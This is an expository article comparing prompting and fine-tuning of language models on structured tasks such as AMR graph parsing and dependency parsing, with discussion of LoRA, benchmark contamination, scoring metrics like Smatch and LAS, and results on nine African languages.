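# Prompting and fine-tuning language models on structured tasks that pretraining barely covered

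## Prompting, fine-tuning and structured outputs

A large language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is to follow a given text. Such models can translate, summarise and answer questions from a plain request. They tend to do worse when the answer must follow a formal structure or use specialist labels that rarely appear in public text, such as a graph of a sentence's meaning, a tree of its grammar, or a program in a language with few users. An engineer can respond by changing the model's input text (prompting) or by training the model further on examples of the task (fine-tuning).

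### What each method changes

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. At each position in a huge body of text, an optimisation procedure adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to raise the probability of the token that comes next. Nobody labels this text for a particular task. Any ability the model has in grammar or chemistry after pretraining is a by-product of predicting text about those subjects.

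A model that has only been pretrained continues text and does not reliably follow requests. Developers therefore train it further on instructions paired with good answers, which is called instruction tuning, and often train it again using human ratings of the answers. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) credits the training on human feedback in particular with improving what models can do from a task description alone. These stages have since become less distinct. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) point out in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that the makers of several models, including Qwen and Olmo 1.7, put instruction data into pretraining.

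Prompting does not change a model's weights. Its standard terms come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. In zero-shot prompting, the model receives only an instruction. In few-shot prompting, the prompt also includes solved examples, called demonstrations; GPT-3 had room for 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly zero-shot, 68.0% with one demonstration and 71.2% with more. Brown and colleagues called the zero-shot setting "unfairly hard" in some cases, because an instruction can leave the format unclear. For example, a person asked to make a table of 200-metre world records may not know which columns to include. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether a model learns a new task from demonstrations or recognises one from its training.

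Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, and the change remains after the prompt is removed. Brown and colleagues write that it usually requires a new dataset of thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for each task. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, so each tuned copy of GPT-3 requires storing another 175 billion weights.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is the common alternative to full fine-tuning and trains far fewer numbers. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) freeze a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns and add the product of two thin matrices. The layer then computes with W + BA, where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r is far smaller than d or k. Training adjusts only B and A. Since B starts at zero, the model at first behaves exactly as before. For a square matrix 12,288 wide, as in GPT-3, full fine-tuning adjusts about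 151 million numbers, while LoRA with r = 4 adjusts 98,304. Hu and colleagues applied LoRA to only some of GPT-3's matrices and cut the file stored per task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

LoRA seems to work almost as well as full fine-tuning. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), full fine-tuning predicted held-out text better than LoRA in all 72 matched comparisons, but LoRA achieved a median 98% of the same improvement while training 3.1% to 12.6% as many parameters. So when LoRA fails to fix a task, the low rank of the added matrices isn't the obvious cause. However, those comparisons average over every token, so the few tokens that decide whether a structure is valid would barely affect the results.

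### Outputs made of parts

*Mapping the Course for Prompt-based Structured Prediction* (Pauk and Pacheco, 2025) uses "structured prediction" to mean predicting several individual but related components of one object. The object may be a tree, a graph, a set of labelled spans of text or a program. The number of possible outputs grows very quickly with the number of components. Classifying a film review as "positive" or "negative" means choosing one of two labels, whereas giving one of ten labels to each of ten words allows ten billion combinations.

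Most of those combinations may be invalid, because the parts constrain one another. Pauk and Pacheco had a model name the moral foundation (care or harm, for example) expressed in each tweet by members of the US Congress and assign a moral role to each entity in it. They prompted for the parts separately and tried five ways of asking, each of which produced more than 1,000 violations of one of the task's two consistency rules. They then passed the model's confidence scores to a solver that picks the best-scoring combination that obeys the rules. This guaranteed that the answers had no violations and also made them somewhat more accurate.

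An output with more parts is also less likely to be entirely correct. If a model gets each part right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will get a 20-part output entirely right about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰) and a 50-part output about 8% of the time. To get 90% of 20-part outputs entirely right, the model would need about 99.5% accuracy on each part.

Real errors are correlated, because they cluster in difficult sentences and because a model that writes token by token bases later parts of its output on earlier mistakes. The same 95% per-part accuracy can therefore produce very different shares of fully correct outputs. If one output in twenty were entirely wrong and the rest had no errors, 95% of outputs would be perfect, whereas none would be if every output had exactly one wrong part.

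### Four things a model may lack

Take the sentence "Imatinib blocks the ABL1 kinase." Suppose that a dataset asks for every drug and protein in it, with positions, and for the relation between them. The expected answer might look like this, with characters counted from zero and each end position falling just past the last letter:

```
T1  DRUG      0   8   Imatinib
T2  PROTEIN  20  31   ABL1 kinase
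R1  INHIBITS  T1  T2
```

A model needs knowledge of the subject to produce this output, in this case that imatinib is a cancer drug and that ABL1 is an enzyme and therefore a protein. It also needs knowledge of the output format, in which lines begin with T or R and refer to one another by number. A scoring program that reads only those lines would give no credit for a correct answer written as an ordinary English sentence.

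The answer also depends on the dataset's conventions, which are labelling or format choices that nobody can deduce from the input. Examples are whether the protein's name includes the word "kinase" and whether the relation is labelled INHIBITS or BLOCKS. A biochemist who had never read the annotation guidelines could only guess. Finally, the answer requires some computation, in this case counting 31 characters. This is trivial for a short script but awkward for a network that receives its input as tokens rather than letters.

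These gaps are hard to tell apart from a model's output. A model that ends the protein's name at character 24, after "ABL1", may be following another dataset's convention, or it may have miscounted. Even gaps in knowledge can be hard to distinguish from gaps in format. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked individual facts through a model's training and tested whether a fact the model could already produce in some question formats also became available in another by the expected point. It did in 72.3% of cases when the other format was multiple choice, but in only 31.9% when it was sentence completion. A wrong answer in one format is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the fact.

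Scores blur the distinction further. Since fully correct outputs are rare, researchers usually give partial credit through F1, which combines precision and recall. Suppose the reference annotation contains ten names and a model proposes eight, six of them right. Precision, the share of predictions that are right, is 6/8 or 75%. Recall, the share of right answers found, is 6/10 or 60%. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60), or about 67%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two, so a model cannot score well by proposing everything or by proposing only its safest guess. Under exact matching, a model that returned "Imatinib" and "ABL1" for the sentence above would get one of the two names right, so its precision, recall and F1 on names would all be 50%, even though it made no error in the biology.

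Some results are given as macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for each label so that rare labels count as much as common ones; micro-F1 pools the counts across labels before computing F1. On the moral-foundation task, Pauk and Pacheco report a macro-F1 of 0.577 for OpenAI's GPT-5 when it wrote the whole structure from a few-shot prompt. A smaller system from 2021, trained on the task's own data, had reached 0.723. For the roles, GPT-5 scored 0.535 and the smaller system 0.592. The trained system may have done better because it had learned more about moral language or because it had learned the annotators' habits, and it is impossible to tell which from F1 alone.

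### Coverage and how to estimate it

Coverage is how much of a task's inputs, output format and labelling rules appeared in the training text. For example, a training corpus may contain thousands of articles about kinase inhibitors but no annotated files. With more coverage, it may contain annotated files that follow different rules, solved examples of the same task, or the test questions themselves.

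Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the public training data of the open model Olmo 3 for "semantic duplicates", meaning training items that pose the same problem as a test item in different words. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 75.9% of the problems they took from the programming-contest site CodeForces. They found none for MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as stories. These figures are minimums because the search covered all of the later training data but only 1% of the pretraining text. No single standard filter would have removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

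When Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half of MuSR, accuracy on the other half rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%. The gain may not extend far beyond that type of item. Accuracy on a related set of detective puzzles stayed flat, but this is weak evidence because the model was close to guessing on them from the start.

Familiarity with a question format also affects test scores. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 models and found that those trained after November 2023 beat older ones with equal pretraining compute by about 7 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and by 19 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The lead disappeared after they fine-tuned all the models on the same task data. On two other tests, the newer models led only after the researchers recast the questions as multiple choice. The newer models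 had apparently been trained more on that format, which a search for leaked test questions would not have detected.

Most leading developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders have to estimate coverage indirectly. One way is to count public files, such as the repositories in a given programming language. This is easy but gives only a rough estimate, because developers filter their data, repeat some of it and buy or generate more. Another way is to test a model on material newer than its training cutoff, the date at which its training text ends. A fuller version compares scores on datasets from before and after the cutoff.

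Li and Flanigan (2023) made the best-known comparison of that sort in *Task Contamination*. Task contamination means that a task's training examples appear in the pretraining data, so a "zero-shot" test is no longer zero-shot. They tested 12 models, from early GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 and the open models of the time, on 16 classification datasets, and checked whether each model did better than always giving the most frequent label. Models did so far more often on datasets older than their training data. There were 51 pairings of a model with a newer dataset in which Li and Flanigan could not get the model to reproduce examples of the task. The model beat the most-frequent-label baseline by a statistically significant margin in only one of them.

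They also checked that the newer datasets were not simply harder, by showing that fine-tuned models were no less accurate on datasets released in later years. Still, a dataset's release date is an imperfect guide to whether a model has seen it. GPT-3 models did suspiciously well on one dataset released after their cutoff, possibly because its creators had run it through OpenAI's service before publishing it. The 1-in-51 figure describes models from early 2023 and does not show how well current models handle unfamiliar tasks.

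The before-and-after method now looks less dependable. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, had a language model write 1,643 questions from mathematics and physics papers and put them to eight models. Accuracy was on average about 2 points higher after the cutoff than before it. When they instead blanked out words in paper abstracts, accuracy fell after the cutoff by 0.7 to 5.3 points, depending on the model. Rewording the problems in LiveCodeBench, a programming test with a well-documented drop, largely removed the drop, even though the same solutions still worked. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the lack of a drop does not show that a benchmark is uncontaminated. New benchmarks also do not stay new for long. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) notes that copies soon spread across repositories and forums, and from there into the next training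 run.

When a model's training data is secret, the claim that pretraining barely covered a task is usually inferred from several weak clues. If the model fails at the task, it remains unclear whether it lacks the knowledge or has an ability that the prompt failed to elicit. It is also unclear when a task requires fine-tuning rather than a better prompt, the relevant documentation or a tool that does the counting.

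## Drawing the meaning of a sentence as a graph

Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR) is a notation for writing the meaning of a sentence as a graph of who does what to whom. *Survey of Abstract Meaning Representation* (Mansouri, 2025) traces its current form to guidelines that Laura Banarescu and others published in 2013. Language models have read vast amounts of English but comparatively few AMR graphs, so converting English sentences to AMR shows how they handle an unfamiliar output format when the input is familiar.

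### Building a graph

In AMR, nodes stand for concepts and labelled edges for the relations between them. In the graph of "The boy wants to go," the top node is `want-01` because wanting is the main event. The number identifies one sense of the verb in PropBank, a catalogue of the senses of English predicates and the numbered roles that go with each. For this sense, ARG0 is the one who wants and ARG1 is the thing wanted.

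An ARG0 edge therefore runs from `want-01` to `boy`, and an ARG1 edge runs to a second event, `go-02`. Somebody has to do the going, and it is the same boy, so another ARG0 edge runs from `go-02` back to the existing `boy` node. When annotators write the graph as text, they give each node a short name so that later lines can refer to it:

```
(w / want-01
   :ARG0 (b / boy)
   :ARG1 (g / go-02
      :ARG0 b))
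```

The bare `b` on the last line is the boy node used a second time. In the English sentence, "go" has no explicit subject, so a parser (a program that turns text into graphs) has to infer it. AMR leaves out a lot, including tense, articles and plurals, so "The boys wanted to go" has the same graph.

Drawing the graph requires some understanding of the sentence and knowledge of many conventions. Nobody could deduce from English alone that this kind of going is sense 2. AMR turns the word "can" into a node called `possible-01`, and it represents "She served as president" with a special frame for organisational roles instead of the verb "serve". Mansouri counts nearly 100 general relations and about 80 types of named entity. "He was absent" and "He was not present" get different graphs, although they mean the same thing.

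Pretraining did cover some material on these graphs. The guidelines for drawing them are online, as are graphs for all of *The Little Prince*. The main dataset, AMR 3.0, has 59,255 English sentences with hand-made graphs, and *Can LLMs Interpret and Leverage Structured Linguistic Representations?* (2025) warns that many models may have seen them in training.

### Scoring a graph with Smatch

The standard score, Smatch, breaks each graph into triples and computes F1 over the triples that match. The graph above has six. Three name the concepts (w is `want-01`, b is `boy`, g is `go-02`) and three give the edges (w to b, w to g, g to b). Suppose a parser misses the reused node and writes a second boy:

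```
(w / want-01
   :ARG0 (b / boy)
   :ARG1 (g / go-02
      :ARG0 (c / boy)))
```

This graph has seven triples, four for concepts and three for edges. Five of them match. The other two, the triple for the extra concept c and the edge leading to it, don't match because c has no partner in the correct graph. Precision is 5/7, recall is 5/6, and F1 is 10/13, or about 0.77. The score is this high even though the parse now means that one boy wants a different boy to go. Mansouri gives an example of the opposite problem, in which a fair paraphrase gets a low score. If the correct graph is for "The dog chased the ball" and the parser produces one for "The canine chased the toy", only three of five triples match and the score is 0.6.

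Node names are arbitrary, so the scorer first has to match the nodes of one graph to those of the other. Smatch looks for the pairing that gives the highest F1. Zeman and Gamba (2026) point out in *Word Alignment-Based Evaluation of Uniform Meaning Representations* that it pairs as many nodes as it can, including unrelated ones that happen to share an attribute. They scored the same 209 automatically produced graphs with Smatch, which gave 0.32, and with a method that mainly pairs nodes linked to the same words, which gave 0.25. Some of a low Smatch score may therefore come from accidental overlap.

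### GPT-4 and its predecessors in 2023

In *You Are An Expert Linguistic Annotator*, Ettinger, Hwang and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 to draw AMR graphs for 30 sentences. Ten came from AMR 3.0, ten from *The Little Prince*, and ten from web pages published in 2023, whose graphs the models could not have seen. The zero-shot prompt was a one-sentence request for an AMR parse. The five-shot prompt added five similar sentences with their correct graphs.

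Ettinger and colleagues graded the graphs by hand and fairly leniently, accepting synonyms and ignoring wrong sense numbers. For the overall verdict, an AMR expert judged whether each graph could be valid under the guidelines, even if it differed from the reference, and overlooked small formatting errors. The table gives the share of graphs that passed each check, to the nearest 10%.

| Prompt | Model | Basic format | Main event | Top node | Fully acceptable |
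|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | GPT-3 | 70% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| Zero-shot | ChatGPT | 70% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| Zero-shot | GPT-4 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 0% |
| Five-shot | GPT-3 | 100% | 70% | 50% | 0% |
| Five-shot | ChatGPT | 100% | 80% | 50% | 0% |
| Five-shot | GPT-4 | 100% | 70% | 60% | 10% |

The top node is sometimes harder to find than the main event, because AMR may put a concept such as contrast or possibility above it. Giving the models five demonstrations helped them find both, but only about three graphs were fully acceptable, all from GPT-4. Perfect graphs were rare partly because the graphs are long, but zero-shot GPT-4 also made large errors, missing the main event in more than half the sentences.

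Memorisation does not seem to explain the models' correct answers. Zero-shot GPT-4 found the main event in six of the ten AMR 3.0 sentences and in three of the ten from each of the other sources. Ettinger and colleagues saw no noteworthy difference between the old and new sentences, although with ten sentences per group they could have missed a moderate one.

They also compared GPT-4's five-shot graphs with those of AMRBART, a parser made by fine-tuning a much smaller pretrained model on AMR data. AMRBART scored between 0.75 and 0.79 on the three sets of sentences. GPT-4 scored 0.42 on AMR 3.0 and 0.26 on the 2023 sentences, partly because the Smatch program could not read many of its graphs. The 100% for basic format therefore holds only for a human reader who tolerates such errors. A script that kept the first graph, deleted surplus closing brackets and renamed duplicate nodes raised the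 score on the 2023 sentences from 0.26 to 0.40, and repairs by hand raised it to 0.47. Even after the hand repairs, GPT-4 trailed AMRBART by 0.24 to 0.32 on every set.

### Asking for the same analysis in plain English

To test whether the notation caused the errors, Ettinger and colleagues asked the models for much of the same analysis in ordinary language. The prompt told the model to identify the sentence's primary event, then its arguments (the participants), then the modifiers of each (details such as time, manner or a describing adjective). It asked for no brackets, node names or sense numbers, and it included no demonstrations.

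| Answer format | Model | All arguments found | All event modifiers found | All argument modifiers found | Something wrongly added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph, five-shot | GPT-3 | 40% | 40% | 10% | 40% |
| Graph, five-shot | ChatGPT | 40% | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| Graph, five-shot | GPT-4 | 50% | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| Plain English | GPT-3 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 40% |
| Plain English | ChatGPT | 60% | 40% | 20% | 30% |
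| Plain English | GPT-4 | 60% | 40% | 40% | 30% |

GPT-4 also made some of the same individual errors when it drew graphs and when it answered in English. In "He woke to an angry house and darkness in the windows", the man wakes to two things at once, but GPT-4 split the sentence into two separate events both times.

The argument from these results runs as follows:

1. If the notation alone caused the errors, the models would make far fewer of them in plain English.
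2. The plain-English prompt asked for the same analysis, and the models understood what it asked.
3. The models made about as many errors in plain English, and often similar ones.
4. Therefore the notation alone did not cause the errors, and the models may have had a real weakness in analysing sentence meaning.

Ettinger and colleagues state their conclusion cautiously, and the small sample is one reason for caution. With 30 sentences, a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 18 points either way. The study could easily have missed a real improvement of 10 or 15 points, so the finding of "about as many errors" is imprecise.

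The comparison was also uneven, because the graph prompt included five demonstrations and the English prompt had none. Ettinger and colleagues mention in a footnote that the English answers identified the main event about as often as the five-shot graphs did, 70% to 80% of the time. The zero-shot graphs identified it 40% of the time. Dropping the notation seems to have helped with the main event about as much as adding five worked examples did. This suggests that the unfamiliar format hid some ability, at least in the zero-shot test.

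The plain-English prompt dropped AMR's notation but may have kept its conventions, because it used terms that linguists define in particular ways. In "There was no issue as we boarded the train", GPT-4 treated the boarding as the main event. The markers counted this as an error because the main point is that there was no issue. A reader without training in AMR might well make the same choice. If a model doesn't know the rule for choosing a main event, it will make the same mistake in either format, and the repeated mistake will look like a failure to understand the sentence.

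Ettinger and colleagues deliberately did little prompt engineering. They argue that failing a clear prompt counts as a failure, and that a model that needs special phrasing is brittle. That standard is sensible for deciding whether to use a model as an annotator without further work. It is less suited to finding out what the model can do, since they didn't give it the AMR guidelines or a chance to correct its brackets. The models they tested are now more than three years old.

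The test is evidence against the simplest explanation, that the models analysed every sentence correctly and made mistakes only when writing the graph. The waking example is hard to explain by either notation or convention. But we can't tell from similar error rates in two formats how much of the failure came from missing knowledge.

Nguyen, Staiano and Sullivan (2026), in *On the (In)effectiveness of AMR Augmentation for Large Language Models*, tested for knowledge of the relations in AMR graphs without asking a model to analyse a sentence. They took 178 sentences with AMR graphs and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 restate each graph's relations as short English statements. They then measured the perplexity of those statements for two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Perplexity is lower when a model assigns the text a higher probability. If a model could not work out the relations from the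 sentence, showing it the graph should lower the perplexity a great deal.

Llama's perplexity was 4.42 when it was given only the sentence, 3.64 when it was also given the graph, and 3.72 when Nguyen and colleagues removed the graph's relations and left only a list of its concepts. For Qwen the figures were 19.11, 14.91 and 14.34, so the list helped slightly more than the full graph. The relations therefore added almost nothing. The pattern was the same after Nguyen and colleagues trained the models to turn graphs into sentences, which they learned to do almost as well as a specialised system, so an inability to read AMR probably doesn't explain this.

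Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the models already extract these relations from plain text. They also fine-tuned both models on nine practical tasks, such as translation and paraphrase detection, with and without AMR graphs in the input. Only 2 of 36 comparisons showed a significant difference, one in each direction, which is about what chance would produce and fits their conclusion. The perplexity result is weaker evidence than it may seem, however, because the statements reuse many words from the sentence. A model could predict much of "the boy wants something" without identifying who goes.

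### Training on the notation

Fine-tuning produces much better graphs than prompting did in any of these tests. Ho (2025), in *Evaluation of Finetuned Large Language Models in Abstract Meaning Representation Parsing*, used LoRA to train four open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on the roughly 55,600 training sentences of AMR 3.0. The best, Llama-3.2 with 3 billion parameters, reached a Smatch score of 0.804, and the others scored from 0.779 to 0.793. Specialised parsers score up to about 0.85.

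Ho reports a test on 1,722 sentences, but that is the size of the dataset's development set, and the test set has 1,898. Ho also scored the models separately on the test set's six subsets and got between 0.30 and 0.52, which is hard to reconcile with an overall score near 0.80. Without scores for the same models before fine-tuning, the size of the gain is unknown. Still, 0.80 is plausible, since other groups have repeatedly reached 0.80 or more by training pretrained models on the same data.

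Some bookkeeping errors remained after training. On a larger set of machine-made graphs, Ho's Llama model produced a structurally valid graph for 99% of sentences whose graphs were six levels deep, but for only 76% of those whose graphs were twelve levels deep. Phi-3.5 had a lower Smatch score but produced valid graphs for 93% of the sentences at twelve levels.

*How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* (Kumar, Ozaki and colleagues, October 2026), a study of how to tell when a parser's output can be trusted, reports the most recent scores for models with no AMR training. On the AMR 3.0 test set, six specialised parsers scored between 0.77 and 0.84. The two untrained general-purpose models, Qwen3-32B and Ministral-14B, scored 0.12 and 0.09, so Kumar and colleagues left them out of the main study.

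Both scores are lower than GPT-4's in 2023, even before GPT-4's graphs were repaired, and far below what Ho reports for a fine-tuned model with a tenth as many weights as Qwen3-32B. With a score of 0.12, many of Qwen's outputs were probably malformed, because Smatch tends to give even a poor graph some credit for accidental matches if the program can read it. The score is therefore not the share of the meaning that Qwen understood. Kumar and colleagues take the scores to show how hard it is for a general-purpose model to write valid AMR structures. A script like the one Ettinger and colleagues used might have raised the scores considerably.

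### Uniform Meaning Representation

Uniform Meaning Representation (UMR), a successor to AMR, adds tense, aspect and links between sentences and is meant to work for many languages. Researchers can see more clearly what fine-tuning contributes with UMR, because they can start with parsers that already handle AMR well. *SETUP* (Markle, Gutierrez Bach and Wein, 2025) first converted the output of five AMR parsers into UMR with hand-written rules. The best combination scored 0.36 on the English UMR data. The paper then fine-tuned the same parsers on about 23,000 English sentences with UMR graphs, and the best reached 0.89 on held-out sentences.

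Much of that gain probably came from learning the conventions of one unusual source. Most of the held-out sentences come from players building things together in Minecraft. When a player says "I meant behind", the correct graph contains nodes called `cartesian-framework-91` and `relative-to-builder`. Knowledge of English alone isn't enough to predict those labels, but the fine-tuned model reproduced both. On the sentences that did not come from Minecraft, the rule-based conversion had already scored up to 0.65 without any UMR training.

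The training also transferred poorly to ordinary sentences. Given "Yes, even flowers have thorns", the same fine-tuned model made "confirming" the main event in the graph, turned "even" into "even if", and left out the verb "have". Markle and colleagues blame the small share of ordinary sentences in the training data. A score of 0.89 on this test set is therefore weak evidence of how well the model would parse newspaper text.

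Zeman and Gamba describe research on UMR parsers as quite limited so far. A search of preprints in December 2026 found no test of that year's frontier models on AMR or UMR. It remains open whether a current model could match the fine-tuned parsers if its prompt included the guidelines and PropBank's list of roles, and a program gave it feedback on unbalanced brackets.

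## Tagging words and drawing dependency trees

A dependency tree shows a sentence's grammatical structure by linking each word to the word it depends on. Its only nodes are the words, so writing one takes much less bookkeeping than writing an AMR graph. The notation is also far more common online. Linguists have published trees for more than 150 languages under a shared scheme called Universal Dependencies (UD). Researchers have tested models on common and rare languages, with familiar and unfamiliar labels, so the results help show whether errors come from the rare language or the unfamiliar labels.

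### Scoring a parse

The table shows an analysis of "I'm just speculating now", an example from *Step-by-step Instructions and a Simple Tabular Output Format* (Matsuda, Ma and Asahara, 2025). The last two columns show the output of an imaginary parser that makes two mistakes.

| No. | Word | Tag | Correct head | Correct relation | Parser's head | Parser's relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I | PRON | 4 | nsubj | 4 | nsubj |
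| 2 | 'm | AUX | 4 | aux | 4 | cop |
| 3 | just | ADV | 4 | advmod | 5 | advmod |
| 4 | speculating | VERB | 0 | root | 0 | root |
| 5 | now | ADV | 4 | advmod | 4 | advmod |

The part-of-speech tag gives the word's class. UD has 17 tags, including PRON for pronouns and AUX for auxiliary verbs. The head is the number of the word that this word depends on, and a head of 0 marks the root, the word at the top of the tree. The relation is the type of link, such as `nsubj` for a subject or `advmod` for an adverb that modifies another word.

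The unlabelled attachment score (UAS) is the percentage of words with the right head. The parser attached "just" to "now", as if the speaker had meant "just now", so it got four of the five heads right and its UAS is 80%. The labelled attachment score (LAS) is the percentage of words with both the right head and the right relation. The parser labelled "'m" a copula (`cop`), which is its role in "I'm tired", so only three of the five words have both right and its LAS is 60%. Some studies leave out punctuation or treat subtypes of a relation differently, so scores from different papers are only roughly comparable.

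The gap between the two scores comes from words given the right head but the wrong relation name. A reader who understands the sentence can tell that "now" goes with "speculating", but not that UD calls the link `advmod`. A wide gap therefore suggests that the model hasn't learned UD's conventions, but it doesn't prove this, because telling an object from a modifier also takes some grasp of the grammar.

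The choice of heads also depends on convention. Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD), a variant of UD, makes the auxiliary "'m" the root of this sentence and attaches both "I" and "speculating" to it. A parser that drew a perfect UD tree would get at least three of the five heads wrong under SUD. The gap between UAS and LAS can therefore understate how much unfamiliar conventions lower a parser's score.

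### Word classes under other names

Tagging is the easier task, and an early experiment on it separated knowledge of word classes from knowledge of their labels. In *Prompting Language Models for Linguistic Structure*, Blevins, Gonen and Zettlemoyer (2022) gave GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion weights, ten tagged English sentences and a new sentence to tag. For each word, their program picked whichever of the 17 labels the model rated most probable, so the model could not make a formatting error. The program then added the word and its label to the prompt. With no demonstrations, the model tagged about 17% of words correctly, compared with 5.8% for random guessing.

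They then changed the labels in the demonstrations and left everything else alone.

| Labels in the ten demonstrations | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| UD's own labels, such as ADJ | 83.6% |
| English names, such as "adjective" | 78.1% |
| Arbitrary numbers from 11 to 27 | 62.0% |
| UD's labels, swapped among the classes | 41.4% |

UD's labels appeared in the model's pretraining data. Blevins and colleagues searched the Pile, the public text collection used to train GPT-NeoX, and found about 33,000 lines in UD's file format for the label NOUN alone. The likely source is GitHub, which hosts the UD treebanks (collections of hand-checked trees) and supplied part of the Pile. The researchers found none of their test sentences in the Pile.

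The 5.4-point drop with English names is their estimate of how much the model gained from having seen labelled data. The result with numbers is more informative, because the number 14 has no inherent connection to adjectives. To reach 62%, the model had to tell word classes apart and work out from ten sentences which number went with which class. Some of the 62% may come from copying, since words like "the" recur in the demonstrations with their numbers attached.

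When the labels were swapped, 61.4% of the model's errors came from giving a word its real UD label instead of the one in the demonstrations. Familiar labels therefore help when the dataset uses them in the usual sense, but they can cause errors when it redefines them.

Drawing whole trees was much harder. *Better Benchmarking LLMs for Zero-Shot Dependency Parsing* (Ezquerro, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares, 2025) compared open models with "uninformed" baselines, which produce a tree without using the words in the sentence. Most models did no better than the best of these baselines. The newest and largest Llama models beat them in most languages but still scored low.

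### Nine African languages

*AfriSUD* (Buzaaba, Dione and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on languages and labels that are both less common online. Native speakers drew SUD trees for 9,564 sentences in Hausa, Naija (Nigerian Pidgin), Wolof, Yorùbá, Efik, Swahili, Kinyarwanda, Runyankore and isiXhosa. The sentences come mostly from news, and the treebanks range from 464 sentences in isiXhosa to 1,491 in Swahili.

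The prompt contained the sentence, a numbered list of its words, and an instruction to return each word's dictionary form, tag, head and relation as structured data. It also named SUD and included a note that auxiliaries, prepositions and copulas may be heads. The published prompt does not list SUD's relation names, so a model with no demonstrations had to recall them. In other runs, the prompt also included one or five randomly chosen sentences in the same language, with their trees.

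The table gives averages over the nine languages. The last column is LAS divided by UAS, or roughly how often a system chose the right relation once it had the right head.

| System | Demonstrations | Tags | UAS | LAS | Right relation, given right head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 80.2 | 65.8 | 42.4 | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 | 86.7 | 73.0 | 59.2 | 81% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 76.4 | 40.4 | 16.5 | 41% |
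| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 83.8 | 66.5 | 52.5 | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 72.3 | 36.1 | 8.0 | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 78.6 | 52.8 | 37.3 | 71% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0 | 64.4 | 38.5 | 6.1 | 16% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5 | 72.7 | 51.8 | 35.1 | 68% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0 | 60.1 | 31.2 | 2.9 | 9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5 | 66.6 | 48.2 | 33.9 | 70% |
| Gemma-3-12B, fine-tuned | none | 80.9 | 66.9 | 58.0 | 87% |
| Stanza | none | 88.4 | 84.4 | 77.5 | 92% |

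Stanza is a conventional parser that learns from the treebanks and is not a general-purpose language model.

With one demonstration, GPT-5.2's LAS rose from 16.5 to 39.9, and with five it reached 52.5. One sentence cannot teach a model much Yorùbá, so the zero-shot score badly understated what GPT-5.2 could do. The demonstrations also raised its UAS by 26 points, as one would expect if the model had been following the wrong rules for choosing heads.

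Buzaaba and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-12B on training sentences from all nine languages. Its LAS was 24.1 points above its five-shot result and only 1.2 below Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Learning the label names explains about 8 points of that gain, estimated by keeping Gemma's five-shot heads and assuming it chose relations as well as the fine-tuned model did. The rest came from attaching more words to the correct heads.

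Demonstrations helped little with some labels. SUD uses `comp:poss` for certain possessives, and nearly all the examples are in Kinyarwanda. Without demonstrations, Gemini found the right head for 65% of these words but never gave the right relation, most often labeling them as objects. With five demonstrations, it got both right only 7.5% of the time. Five Kinyarwanda sentences of average length would contain seven or eight uses of `comp:poss`, so the label almost certainly appeared in the demonstrations. Gemini may have failed to infer when the label applies, or it may have defaulted to a more familiar one, as GPT-NeoX did.

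Gemini also made structural errors. Naija can string several auxiliaries together, as in "don … dey … fit … go". SUD links each one to the next in a chain, but Gemini attached them side by side as objects. Across all auxiliary relations, Gemini found the right head only 39% of the time.

### Rare languages or rare labels

The AfriSUD averages mix two difficulties, since a model may be weak in both Efik and SUD. Comparing Efik with Hausa helps to separate them. Stanza attached 92.8% of Hausa words correctly, its best result in any of the nine languages, so Hausa is fairly easy to parse for a model that has learned SUD's conventions. With five demonstrations, Gemini attached only 68.6% correctly and had an LAS of 50.4, while the fine-tuned Gemma, a much smaller model, reached 64.9. Gemini's low score is more likely due to weakness in SUD's conventions than in Hausa.

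Efik was difficult for every system, including Stanza, which reached an LAS of only 58.3. GPT-5.2 tagged 55.9% of Efik words correctly without demonstrations, compared with 71.3% in Hausa and 85.2% in Naija. The 17 tags are the same in every language, so tagging accuracy is a rough measure of how well a model has learned the language itself, and GPT-5.2 has probably learned little Efik.

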